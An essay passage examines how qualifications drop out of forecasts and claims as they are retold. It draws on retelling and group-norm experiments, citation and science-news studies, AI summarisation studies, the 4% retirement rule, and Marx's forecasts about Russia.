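Kreiss and colleagues also found that, when a crime story had weak evidence, readers of retellings with more hedges thought the author was less convinced of the suspects' guilt, but the readers' own beliefs did not clearly differ. This is a correlation, and the retellings with more hedges also differed in other ways. If the same pattern holds for forecasts, cutting the hedges may mainly make the forecaster look more dogmatic, as has happened to Keynes.

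Both experiments found that retelling doesn't consistently increase confidence. One spoken retelling almost erased the distinction between strong and weak economic forecasts, while the effect of the original evidence lasted through several written retellings of the crime stories. This may be partly because writing gives people more time to think of what they have left out. The crime stories also stated the strength of the evidence in a separate sentence at the end, which may have been easier to remember than a "might" in the middle of an argument.

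AI systems may pass on information differently from people. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied information passing from one AI system to another and found that the main points of a story survived while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. People rated the resulting versions as more credible and polished, although they remembered the facts less well and found the material less balanced. Human retellers are less fluent, but that may not explain the difference, because Graeber and colleagues found that hesitations in a retelling had no effect on how reliable listeners thought the original forecast was. Length may matter more, because readers of the crime stories trusted the author less as the stories got shorter.

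### Groups that replace their members

Retelling experiments show how a forecast loses its qualifications, but not why a group would keep upholding the version that remains. To study that, psychologists have used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. People who estimate aloud in a group how far it moves tend to settle on a shared range. Because the light is stationary, participants have no real distance to find, and an experimenter can plant a false estimate.

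In 1961, R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group's inflated estimates of distance would persist as its members were replaced. MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes the experiment in detail. Participants left to themselves estimated about 4 inches on average. Jacobs and Campbell added collaborators who reported 15 or 16 inches, then replaced the group members one by one, starting with the collaborators. In the strongest version, three of the first four members were collaborators. Jacobs and Campbell thought such conditions might produce a tradition that would not weaken, but estimates fell towards the natural level in every version, and the number of collaborators made little clear difference. They suggested that each newcomer judged slightly lower than the older members, and so set a slightly lower example for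 the next.

Later researchers emphasise different things. MacNeil and Sherif describe a rapid collapse, while Baum, Richerson and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, stress that the exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last collaborator had gone. Both descriptions can be true, because the norm faded quickly compared with a real tradition but still outlasted its founders, and some of the people who kept it going had never met them.

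MacNeil and Sherif thought that Jacobs and Campbell had chosen an implausible norm, because their collaborators' estimates stayed within a one-inch range, whereas natural estimates vary over about 7 inches. In MacNeil and Sherif's own experiment, published in 1976, the collaborators' estimates varied about as much as natural ones, from 9 to 15 inches in some groups (a moderate exaggeration) and from 15 to 21 inches in others. Each group consisted of four teenage boys who didn't know one another, and each boy gave 30 estimates before the next replacement. After the three collaborators had left, the researchers followed the groups for eight more generations. In comparison groups without collaborators, the median estimate stayed between 4 and 6 inches.

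| Generation after the last collaborator left | Moderate norm: newcomer's estimates within range | Moderate norm: group median | Extreme norm: newcomer's estimates within range | Extreme norm: group median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 11.2 in | 55% | 16.5 in |
| 2 | 82% | 10.5 in | 23% | 12.5 in |
| 4 | 70% | 9.5 in | 5% | 7.7 in |
| 6 | 29% | 8.2 in | 0% | 6.5 in |
| 8 | 25% | 7.5 in | 0% | 6.0 in |

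If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the room from the fourth generation onwards had ever heard a collaborator. Yet 70% of the newcomer's estimates in the moderate groups fell within the range the collaborators had invented.

A rough calculation shows how quickly each norm faded. Suppose that every replacement removes a fixed share of the distance between the group's median and the natural level, which was about 4.5 inches. In the moderate groups, the median was 12 inches when the last collaborator was present and 7.5 inches eight generations later, so the distance shrank from 7.5 inches to 3. If k is the share that survives each replacement, then:

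7.5 × k⁸ = 3, so k ≈ 0.89

In the extreme groups, the distance shrank from 12 inches to 1.5, which gives k ≈ 0.77. So the moderate exaggeration shrank by about 11% with each replacement and halved after about six, while the extreme one shrank by about 23% and halved in fewer than three.

If newcomers had mixed what they heard with what they saw in fixed proportions, the two rates would have been the same. Newcomers seem to have given less weight to a norm that was further from what they saw. From the fourth generation on, the groups that started with the bigger exaggeration gave lower estimates than the others. A slightly exaggerated forecast might likewise outlast a wildly exaggerated one, because fewer newcomers would notice anything odd about it.

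Each condition had only two groups, so these rates are very approximate. MacNeil and Sherif also didn't test their explanation for Jacobs and Campbell's result, because they gave every norm about the same width. And they put the light 16 feet away rather than 8, which itself affects how far the light seems to move.

Arbitrary rules survived in a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan. Three people who couldn't communicate each had to name a number so that the total matched a target. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters assigned each group either an easy one or a difficult one. Groups with difficult procedures had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation. Groups with easy procedures kept them for all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy. This suggests that an arbitrary rule can last indefinitely if following it takes no extra effort.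 But the experimenters themselves explained the procedure to each newcomer, so the groups didn't have to pass it on unaided. A company that puts a forecast in its training manual would be doing something similar.

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, asked whether a norm lasts longer when people see it as part of an institution. She also used the moving light, but varied what participants believed about their situation. Some thought they were working with another person, some thought they belonged to an organisation whose members came and went, and some thought the more experienced member also held a named office in that organisation. Zucker measured how uniform the estimates were across generations, and how well people maintained them and resisted an attempt to change them. All three increased with the degree of institutionalisation.

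Everyone saw the same kind of light, so the difference came from the labels. Participants may have believed that an office-holder knew more, or taken the label as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. Either way, the groups of strangers in the other light experiments probably gave up their norms sooner than members of an established organisation would have. Zucker's result also supports her view that a norm can persist without anyone punishing those who depart from it.

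### From confidence and lights to conditions and forecasts

Graeber and colleagues varied how reliable a forecast was, and Kreiss and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence for a claim. Neither team gave people a statement of the form "if A, then B" and checked whether they kept the condition A. Their results apply directly to the loss of statements about confidence, but only by analogy to the loss of conditions.

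The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the two explanations for the loss of reliability information have different implications for conditions. If people forget to mention reliability because expressions of it all sound alike, they should pass on conditions more often, since a condition like "if the government rebuilds the harbour" belongs to one forecast and is easy to remember. If they leave reliability out because nobody asks, they could omit conditions just as often, since people who want to know whether a town will grow may seldom ask what its growth depends on. A condition may also survive in a distorted form. A speaker who says "they're rebuilding the harbour, so the town will grow" has remembered the condition but turned it from a supposition into a fact.

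A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Speakers would hear the harbour forecast and pass it on, and listeners would estimate the town's chance of growing. The experimenter would then tell the listeners that the government had cancelled the harbour, and ask them again. Listeners who had heard the condition should lower their estimates, while those who had heard only "the town will grow" would have much less reason to. Comparing the change in their estimates with the change among people who heard the original forecast would show how much of the condition had survived, whatever words the speakers had used.

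The replacement experiments have a different problem, because judging a light isn't much like believing a forecast. Newcomers saw the light for themselves in every round, which seems to have pulled each group back towards the natural estimate. Somebody who joins an organisation that expects a war in twenty years can't check the forecast in this way, so it could last much longer than an inherited estimate of distance. The participants also had little at stake. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledged this, and thought that attitudes on matters such as politics and religion could last for generations even after circumstances had made them harmful. Outside the laboratory, however, critics and rivals might shorten the life of a bad forecast.

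One replacement experiment comes closer to forecasting, because its groups had to judge which of two options would pay better. Baum and colleagues had groups of four students choose between two kinds of word puzzle and replaced one student every 12 minutes. Each puzzle took about a minute. Solving a red one earned each student 10 cents, while solving a blue one earned 25 cents but brought a compulsory break. Red therefore paid about 10 cents a minute, while blue paid about 12.5 cents with a one-minute break, 8.3 cents with a two-minute break and 6.3 cents with a three-minute break. So "red pays better" was a conditional claim, true only if the break lasted more than about a minute and a half.

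With three-minute breaks, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two-minute breaks, most groups preferred red, but two later shifted towards blue for a time. With one-minute breaks, groups showed only a weak and unstable preference for blue. Older members explained the choice to newcomers, and observers noted whether each explanation was accurate, inaccurate or merely an instruction. The whole group had to agree on a colour before each puzzle, which put some pressure on anyone who disagreed.

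The break stayed the same length throughout each session, so no group needed to remember that its preference depended on that length. Shortening the break from three minutes to one halfway through a session would remove the reason for choosing red. A group that had passed on "choose red because the breaks are long" should then switch to blue fairly soon, while one that had passed on only "choose red" might keep choosing it and lose money for several generations.

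## What citation and news studies show

Scientific papers and news reports form longer chains than those in laboratory experiments. Their authors' funding or reputation may depend on a claim, and researchers can check the exact wording at every step. Some studies follow a single claim, collecting every paper that states it and checking what each cited source contains. Others match thousands of findings with reports of them and compare the two versions. The two methods have given rather different results.

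### One claim in 242 papers

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscle. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that addressed this belief, with 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

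He compared ten papers that reported data from patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

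The first of the three distortions Greenberg describes is citation bias, which means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical papers received the rest. No author published a rebuttal of the critical data. The laboratory that produced the supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones, and never cited one of them again.

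Amplification means building up support for a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. If a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, there are 14 citations but 40 routes from a later paper back to an experiment. Greenberg calls such routes citation paths, and he counted 220,553 supportive ones. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by the same research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold, so the number of paths is a poor measure of the amount of evidence.

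Invention covers several ways of creating a fact out of the literature, such as citing a paper for something it didn't show. One team found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this work as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths.

The kind of invention closest to hardening is what Greenberg calls citation transmutation, in which a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone. It happened to a secondary claim, that β-amyloid builds up before the muscle shows other damage. In one early paper, researchers wrote that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper stated outright that the deposits come before the formation of vacuoles (small cavities in the fibres), citing the early paper as support. In another paper,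 the original researchers wrote that their previous studies had "demonstrated" a similar sequence. Two of the three studies they cited had only proposed it, and the third hadn't mentioned it.

The experimenters themselves removed the "may" from their own hypothesis. Latour and Woolgar would have expected this, but it fits MacKenzie's certainty trough poorly.

Greenberg also requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, which released nine, all of them funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Only one of the nine proposals' 23 citations to patient data was to critical results. One applicant argued that the protein's early build-up justified "our focused investigation" of it, and cited two papers. The first had only proposed that the build-up came early, and the second had called it likely, citing the first. So funding did depend on the hardened version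 of the claim. But the nine proposals seemed to be the ones most relevant to the belief, so eight out of nine isn't an estimate of how often applicants do this.

Greenberg tested how the belief spread, not whether it was true. The critical papers could be wrong, and some authors may have had good reasons to discount them, but they published none. To see how much the omissions mattered, he simulated a literature in which authors who supported the claim also acknowledged comparable critical work available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the most authoritative in the network.

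### News reports can add doubt

Critics often complain that science journalism makes findings sound too certain. In *Against conventional wisdom*, Jensen, Krakow and colleagues (2013) argue that researchers, press officers and journalists all remove uncertainty. The paper cites Lai and Lane's finding that 43% of front-page newspaper stories about science relied on preliminary evidence. Only 18% of those stories called the evidence preliminary or mentioned limitations.

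Jensen and colleagues' main case is breast screening in the United States. For years, campaigners told women to have a mammogram every year from the age of 40. The official panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, had recommended one every one to two years and had acknowledged uncertainties in its reports. In 2009 it downgraded routine screening for women in their forties, and advocacy groups, other health organisations and the public criticised it heavily. Jensen and colleagues blame the criticism on the years of simplified messages. That is plausible, but they don't test it against the simpler explanation that the critics disagreed with the panel about the evidence.

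Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found that news reports on average described findings with less certainty than scientists' abstracts did. They asked trained readers to rate the certainty of scientific findings, then taught a language model to predict the ratings. They applied the model to 6,586 findings that appeared both in an abstract and in a news story about the same paper. The difference remained after they controlled for the field, the journal and the length of the sentence.

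Journalists expressed more uncertainty about numbers, perhaps because they rounded them for general readers, but they were more likely to drop scientists' expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". Writing "roughly 30%" instead of "30.4%" makes a sentence less certain but doesn't tell readers how likely the finding is to hold up. A news report could therefore score as more cautious than the abstract even if it had dropped the most important qualification.

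Pei and Jurgens may also have missed some of the worst cases. They located findings in news stories by looking for verbs such as "find" and "conclude", so they could have missed results that journalists stated as plain fact. They matched findings by shared words, which works badly when somebody has heavily reworded a claim. Their model was poor at recognising uncertainty about conditions, so we can learn little from the study about how often journalists drop an "if".

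*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used human judgements instead. People with degrees in relevant subjects assessed 800 pairs, each matching a finding from a paper with a version of it from a news story or tweet. The level of certainty differed in 60% of pairs. The news story or tweet was more certain in about 33%, which implies that it was less certain in about 27%. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the raters often disagreed.

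The pattern is clearer for scope limits. News reports were more general than the paper in 42.5% of pairs and less general in 28.5%. Tweets were more general in 67.4% and less general in 16.5%. In one example, researchers had found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting. The retold version warned that parents' conversations with kids about weight "could" cause eating disorders. It dropped the scope limit and turned a correlation into a cause, but it also added a hedge, so it would count as more cautious than the original in a study that measured only certainty.

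### Why the studies disagree

Greenberg began with a claim that at least 200 articles had already presented as likely or established, so his study can show how a poorly supported claim gains authority, but not how often this happens. Broad samples are better for estimating frequency, although most findings in them are probably ones that no group has a reason to defend.

A qualification is also more likely to be lost the more steps a claim passes through. Suppose authors drop a qualification 15% of the time at each step, and people who read only the shortened version can't restore it. After one step, 85% of versions still have the qualification, but after five, only 44% do. The studies by Pei and Jurgens and by Wührl and colleagues each looked at a single step, whereas the papers Greenberg studied often cited reviews that cited other reviews.

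Journalists also have little to lose if a finding about muscle disease turns out to be wrong, and may even prefer a story with some disagreement in it. A researcher who has built an animal model on the finding has much more to lose. Greenberg adds that funders want proposals to have a strong hypothesis based on the current literature, which rewards applicants for repeating its claims. So outsiders may be more likely than allies to preserve hedges, at least when the outsiders have read the original.

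### Language models as summarisers

Many people now read research through AI-written summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: broadening a claim about a particular group or quantity to a whole category, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

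When summarising research, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. In one case, researchers had concluded that two specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as effective and safe for such patients, without mentioning dose or duration. For a set of medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in experts' summaries. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their conclusions were. Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

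That study was mainly about scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models change how certain a claim sounds. They had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. In a check against 129 people, the judge matched the group's consensus better than the average individual did.

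| Text | Share with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Scientific findings, paraphrased by models | 38–64% |
| Scientific findings, rewritten as news by models | 44–75% |
| News about the same findings, written by people | 24% |
| Radiology sentences, paraphrased by models | 24–38% |
| Radiology sentences, simplified for patients by models | 13–27% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The comparison with human journalists is rough, because the journalists were writing for real readers and had more context. The 24% is far below the 60% that Wührl and colleagues reported, although both teams drew on the same collection of findings. Wührl's team used tweets as well as news, and its raters scored each version separately. Belem's judge saw both versions together and could answer that there was no clear difference. The choice of method may affect the results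 as much as the journalists' writing does.

Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite. With radiology sentences, the changes accumulated in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, so the models had more of them to remove. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal in the scientific texts, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

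AI may be changing the original papers as well. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning abstracts, found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as common as before. The drop is consistent with AI-assisted writing but doesn't prove that AI caused it. Hedging words are also an imperfect measure of caution, because an author can write that further research is necessary without using any.

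### The 4% rule

In 1994 the financial planner William Bengen published an article on how much retired people could safely withdraw from their savings. Using past returns in the United States, he found that someone who withdrew 4% in the first year and increased that amount with inflation every year after would not have run out of money for at least 30 years, even if they had retired at the worst time in the record. The finding assumed a portfolio with 50% to 75% in shares. Applying it to people who retired later also assumed that future conditions would be no worse than those in the American past.

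Retirement Researcher's *Safe Withdrawal Rates for Retirement and the Trinity Study* describes a 1998 study by three professors at Trinity University in Texas, who used Bengen's method but focused less on his worst-case rate and more on how often various withdrawal rates would have succeeded. Retirement Researcher also explains that a "safe" rate in this literature is one that would have worked in the past, with no guarantee for the future.

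Later summaries were shorter. InvestmentNews' *15 transformational advisers* credits Bengen with demonstrating that 4% is a sustainable rate, though it also describes the portfolio. Medical Economics' *Reconsidering the '4% Rule' for Retirement Withdrawals* (2014) describes a "4% yearly withdrawal" that lets people safely maintain their assets. Taken literally, a 4% yearly withdrawal is a different plan from Bengen's. Someone who retires with $1 million takes $40,000 in the first year under both plans. If inflation is 3% and a crash cuts the savings to $800,000, Bengen's retiree takes $41,200 in the second year, while someone who withdraws 4% of whatever remains takes $32,000. Withdrawing 4% of the remaining balance can never empty the account, but the retiree's income falls with the market.

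Bengen kept revising his advice. *Asset Allocation for a Lifetime* (Bengen, 1996) opens with a client asking whether she must keep so much in shares throughout retirement. Bengen later raised his recommended withdrawal rate to 4.5% after adding shares in smaller companies, and to 4.7% in a 2025 book.

The 4% rule therefore meets some of the tests for hardening, but it looks more like a rule of thumb than a doctrine. The original finding had conditions, popular versions omit them, and advisers have planned around the result for decades. But people criticise it openly without any obvious penalty, and its author changed it in response to new analysis, though it is still called the 4% rule.

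### What readers believed

An adviser may know every condition behind the phrase "4% rule" while the client takes it as a promise, and researchers can't detect that difference from the text alone.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 experts to rate the same scientific conclusions. Some were bare statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were hedged or in the past tense. Laypeople thought the bare statements applied more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, by about a third to half a point on a five-point scale. Participants as a whole judged past-tense versions to be narrower than bare ones but very slightly more credible. Removing a scope limit may therefore lead readers to apply a claim more widely without making them more convinced of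 it.

Greenberg's study has a similar gap, because he inferred what specialists believed from what they published. Some authors may have repeated the β-amyloid claim because they expected reviewers to want it. Others may have doubted it and written nothing, or moved to another topic, and the network doesn't separate them from people who never had an opinion. Citations also don't record penalties for doubting, such as a rejected paper or a warning from a senior colleague, so researchers would have to look for those in interviews, letters and referees' reports.

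## Marx's forecast for Western Europe and the doctrine of historical stages

Records of political movements show who doubted a claim and what consequences they faced better than citations do, because members write letters, hold congresses and denounce one another. Karl Marx's followers left many such records, and Marx's own letters show how widely he thought his best-known forecast applied.

Marx argued that capitalism begins when peasants lose their land and have to work for wages, and that it then creates the conditions for socialism to replace it. Many of his followers came to teach that every society passes through a fixed series of stages, with a long period of capitalism just before socialism. This mattered most in Russia, where socialists might have to wait generations if the stages were fixed. Most people there were peasants, and village communes held about half the land, which they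 shared out among households from time to time.

### The passages in Capital

In the *Preface to the First German Edition* of *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote of tendencies "working with iron necessity towards inevitable results". He added that an industrial country shows a less developed one "the image of its own future". Anyone who read only those lines would reasonably apply them to every country.

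The surrounding paragraphs are about Germany. Marx was warning German readers against imagining they would escape what had happened to English workers, and he twice grouped Germany with "the rest of Continental Western Europe". But he did not explicitly limit his claim to these countries, and he also wrote that a society can neither skip nor legislate away the successive phases of its "normal development", but can only "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

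Marx clearly limited his forecast to Western Europe in the French edition of 1872–75. Anderson (2007), in *Marx's late writings on Russia re-examined*, points out that Marx changed the text to describe the expropriation of the peasants as complete only in England but under way in all the other countries of Western Europe. The first test for hardening excludes excuses invented after a failure. This limit isn't one, because Marx added it before the dispute in which he later relied on it.

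### What Marx told the Russians

In 1877 the Russian writer Nikolai Mikhailovsky defended *Capital* against a hostile reviewer, but credited Marx with a theory of the path every nation must take. In *Letter to Otechestvenniye Zapiski*, addressed to the journal that had printed the article, Marx objected that he had only sketched how capitalism arose in Western Europe. His claim about Russia was conditional. If Russia was to become a capitalist nation on the Western model, it would first have to turn a large part of its peasantry into wage workers, and it would then be subject to capitalism's laws like any other nation.

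Marx gave ancient Rome as a counterexample to any general law. Roman peasants also lost their land while a few people accumulated great fortunes, but the result was slavery and an idle urban mob rather than capitalism.

Marx also wrote that if Russia continued on the path it had followed since 1861, when the Tsar freed the serfs, it would miss "the finest chance that history has ever offered to a nation". He crossed out that paragraph and never posted the letter.

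Four years later the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked Marx whether the commune could develop towards socialism or was bound to perish. If it was doomed, she wrote, socialists could only estimate how many decades the peasants' land would take to pass to the bourgeoisie, and how many centuries capitalism would then need to mature. Marx replied on 8 March 1881, in *Karl Marx to Vera Zasulich*, that the "historical inevitability" of the process was "expressly limited to the countries of Western Europe". He limited it because in the West one form of private property had replaced another, whereas Russian peasants held their land in common, so *Capital* offered no argument for or against the commune's survival. His own research had convinced him that the commune could be the basis of Russia's renewal, but only if the pressures destroying it were first removed.

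He had gone further in unsent drafts. In the longest, which appears in *Marx-Zasulich Correspondence February/March 1881*, he wrote that a commune of this kind could move towards private or collective ownership, and that everything depended on its historical context. In the second draft he wrote that the Western precedent "would prove nothing at all" about Russia, and that he had never heard of the Russian "Marxists" who thought otherwise. He also wrote that Russia's communes would certainly perish if the country were isolated from the rest of the world, and that they had a chance only because Russia could borrow what capitalism had already developed elsewhere.

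In their preface to the 1882 Russian edition of the *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, Marx and Engels made a tentative, conditional prediction that applied only to Russia. They wrote that if "the Russian Revolution becomes the signal for a proletarian revolution in the West", and the two complement each other, Russia's common land "may serve as the starting point for a communist development".

The historian Haruki Wada argued that the condition was Engels's, since the surviving draft is in his handwriting and Marx was ill. Anderson (2025), in *Marx on Communal Villages as Loci of Revolution*, replies that Marx was the senior author of everything the two wrote together. The dispute matters little, because Marx's second draft of his letter to Zasulich had already made the commune's survival depend on the outside world, though it didn't mention a Western revolution.

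These documents reached readers at very different times:

| Document | Written | Who had seen it before publication | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the Russian journal | 1877 | Engels, who found it after Marx's death; Zasulich, from 1884; readers of copies in Russia | 1886 |
| Reply to Zasulich | 1881 | Zasulich, and probably her colleague Pavel Axelrod | 1924 |
| Drafts of the reply | 1881 | The scholar David Riazanov, from 1911, and a few helpers | 1925 |
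| Preface to the *Manifesto* | 1882 | Its authors and translators | 1882 |

*Marx, Trotsky and Lenin on Russia* (M.S., 1942), an article in an American Marxist journal, describes how the reply was found. Riazanov found the drafts among the papers of Marx's son-in-law and asked Zasulich and her closest ally, Georgi Plekhanov, about them. Neither remembered any such correspondence. The letter itself was found in 1923 among Axelrod's papers. Zasulich and Plekhanov had a motive for forgetting it, because by 1911 it contradicted what they taught, but they may also have forgotten it simply because thirty years had passed.

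Most Marxists before 1924 couldn't have read Marx's reply to Zasulich, his plainest statement that the forecast was limited to Western Europe. Russian Marxist leaders had less excuse, because Zasulich had received the reply and Engels had sent her a copy of Marx's 1877 letter. After 1886, Russians who could get hold of an émigré journal could also read that letter.

### From "may" to "must" in Russia

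Plekhanov had once held the narrower view himself. In January 1879, as a populist who hoped to build socialism on the commune, he argued that capitalism was a necessary predecessor of socialism only "in the West". In 1883 he, Zasulich and Axelrod founded the first Russian Marxist group, and two years later his *Our Differences* treated his earlier view as a mistake. He now wrote of socialists who were convinced of the "historical inevitability of capitalism in Russia". Marx had used almost the same phrase to tell Zasulich that this inevitability did not cover Russia.

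Plekhanov made a serious argument that the populists had hardened a conditional forecast of their own. In his account, the radical writer Nikolai Chernyshevsky had shown that communal land could, under certain conditions, pass directly into communism. The length of the capitalist period was an unknown, x, which might be close to zero in some countries. The populists, and at times Chernyshevsky himself, then argued as though x was zero in Russia. Plekhanov replied that "Abstract possibility is not concrete probability", and that anyone who wanted to know about the Russian commune would have to study its statistics. He also had growing evidence that capitalism was spreading in Russia. Marx had said what would follow if Russia became capitalist, so this evidence justified dropping the "if".

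That evidence supported the claim that Russia would have some capitalism, but it didn't show that the capitalist period had to be long. At first, Plekhanov and Zasulich didn't think it would be. According to *Voluntarism, Maximalism, and the Group for the Emancipation of Labor (1883-1892)*, Plekhanov quoted the 1882 preface in 1883, including its "if", and asked whether any populist could disagree with it. In 1884 Zasulich wrote that the immediate future in Russia belonged to capitalism, "but only the immediate future".

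By 1890 she had given this up. She said openly that revolutionary students had failed to build a movement among the workers, and that socialism would be far off even after the Tsar's fall. In the meantime, a workers' party should remain "an opposition and not a governing party", because taking power too early would delay the final victory. Plekhanov, too, came to see only one route to socialism, through the break-up of the commune and the growth of a large working class. Both had stopped treating the route in the 1882 preface as an option, though neither had shown that its condition was false.

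Plekhanov also later revised his account of what he had predicted. When a critic brought up his early writings in 1910, he answered that the passages about an approaching revolution expressed the views of the populists he had been trying to convert, not his own. He said he had really expected a "more or less prolonged process" of economic development. According to the same article, that phrase could describe any finite length of time, so no event could have counted against it.

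### Engels revises the 1882 forecast

Engels, in *Marx, Chernyshevsky, and Economic Stages in Russia* (1894), reviewed the forecast eleven years after Marx's death. The Russian revolution had not come. Railways, taxes and debt were breaking up the communes, and the government had forbidden them to redistribute land more than once every twelve years. Engels declined to say whether enough of the commune survived for the hope he and Marx held in 1882 to be realised. He treated the conditional forecast sensibly by rechecking its conditions and lowering his confidence when he found them less likely to be met.

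In the same essay he made other parts of the forecast firmer. He quoted the 1882 preface as if it had already said what he was now saying, but the two differ in several ways:

| | Preface of 1882 | Essay of 1894 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the West | Its revolution complements a Russian one, which may come first | Its workers must win before others can take the shorter road |
| Scope | The Russian commune | All countries at a pre-capitalist stage |
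| Confidence | Common land "may serve" as a starting point | It is "not only possible but certain" that communal remnants will shorten the road |

Engels still expected a revolution in Russia to help the Western one. But he also called it an "historical impossibility" for a less developed economy to solve the problems of a more developed one. That claim is much closer to a general law of stages than anything Marx had told the Russians. Engels had co-written the original forecast, so the change didn't depend on later followers or on misreading.

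### Kautsky and Bernstein

Marx limited his forecast to Western Europe, which included Germany, so German socialists could apply it without dropping that limit. He had also presented the forecast for Western Europe as inevitable, without attaching a condition. In the letter where he rejected a general theory of history, he repeated the claim from *Capital* that capitalist production "itself begets its own negation" as inexorably as a natural process.

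The German Social Democratic Party put Marx's forecast into its programme at Erfurt in 1891, declaring that economic development led "with natural necessity" to the ruin of small businesses. Karl Kautsky, who drafted the theoretical part and edited the party's leading journal, wrote in his commentary that the replacement of capitalism had become inevitable. Socialists elsewhere, including the Russians, learned from this orthodoxy.

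Eduard Bernstein had drafted the practical part of the same programme. In articles from 1896 and a book in 1899, he compared the forecast with what had happened. The number of property owners was growing, many small firms had survived, and economic crises weren't getting steadily worse. Bernstein concluded that the party should present itself as the party of democratic reform it already largely was, a position his opponents called revisionism.

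Kautsky disputed the statistics and denied that Marx had taught that capitalism would simply collapse. This was ordinary argument, and it restored some qualifications that popular Marxism had lost. Other replies were less open. In *The Initial Phases of the Theory of the Class Struggle*, Plekhanov (1900) warned Marxists against defending the "dead letter" of the doctrine and asked whether events had overtaken its conclusions. He then dismissed Marx's critics as followers of a fashion who had nothing new to offer, and postponed discussion of the *Manifesto*'s individual claims to another booklet.

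In 1903 the party's congress at Dresden condemned revisionism by 288 votes to 11. Doubting the forecast now brought official censure, though Bernstein kept his party membership and his seat in parliament. The party secretary, Ignaz Auer, had already written to him that one doesn't say such things or pass resolutions about them, one simply does them. Auer's advice suggests that the forecast had become what Meyer and Rowan describe, an official belief that an organisation upholds while its daily work goes on separately. The party kept its programme of inevitable revolution and went on campaigning for votes and shorter working hours.

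### Lenin breaks the sequence

The doctrine had greater consequences in Russia, where the Marxists split into Mensheviks and Bolsheviks in 1903. The Mensheviks kept to the position Zasulich had set out in 1890. M.S. calls this a "dogma" that Russia needed a prolonged period of capitalism before workers could try for socialism. M.S. was writing for the other side, but the Mensheviks' conduct in 1917 largely fits the description. When the Tsar fell in February, they supported a government led by liberals, and later joined it, because they thought it was too early for a workers' government.

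The Bolsheviks had accepted much of the same scheme. Lenin wrote in 1894 that socialism couldn't be the immediate aim, although a revolution could go as far as nationalising the land. When he adopted a new agrarian programme in 1905, Bolsheviks in Saratov called it a "capitulation" to the populists, according to Shanin (2018). In April 1917 he returned from exile and told his party to prepare to take power. Most of its leaders in the capital disagreed at first but accepted his position within weeks, and the party took power in October.

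The Bolsheviks quickly abandoned a doctrine that Marxists had defended for a quarter of a century once it became an obstacle to taking power. It helped that Lenin had the standing to overrule it, which fits Weber's account that a living founder can withdraw a teaching more easily than an heir can. The opportunity alone doesn't explain the change, since the Mensheviks had the same opportunity and kept to the sequence of stages.

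It is hard to say whether events proved the Mensheviks wrong. M.S. thought that 1917 confirmed Leon Trotsky's theory that Russian workers could go straight from a democratic revolution to a socialist one. But M.S. also considered the Soviet Union of 1942 a "reactionary monstrosity" and not socialist at all. A Menshevik could have blamed that outcome on taking power too early.

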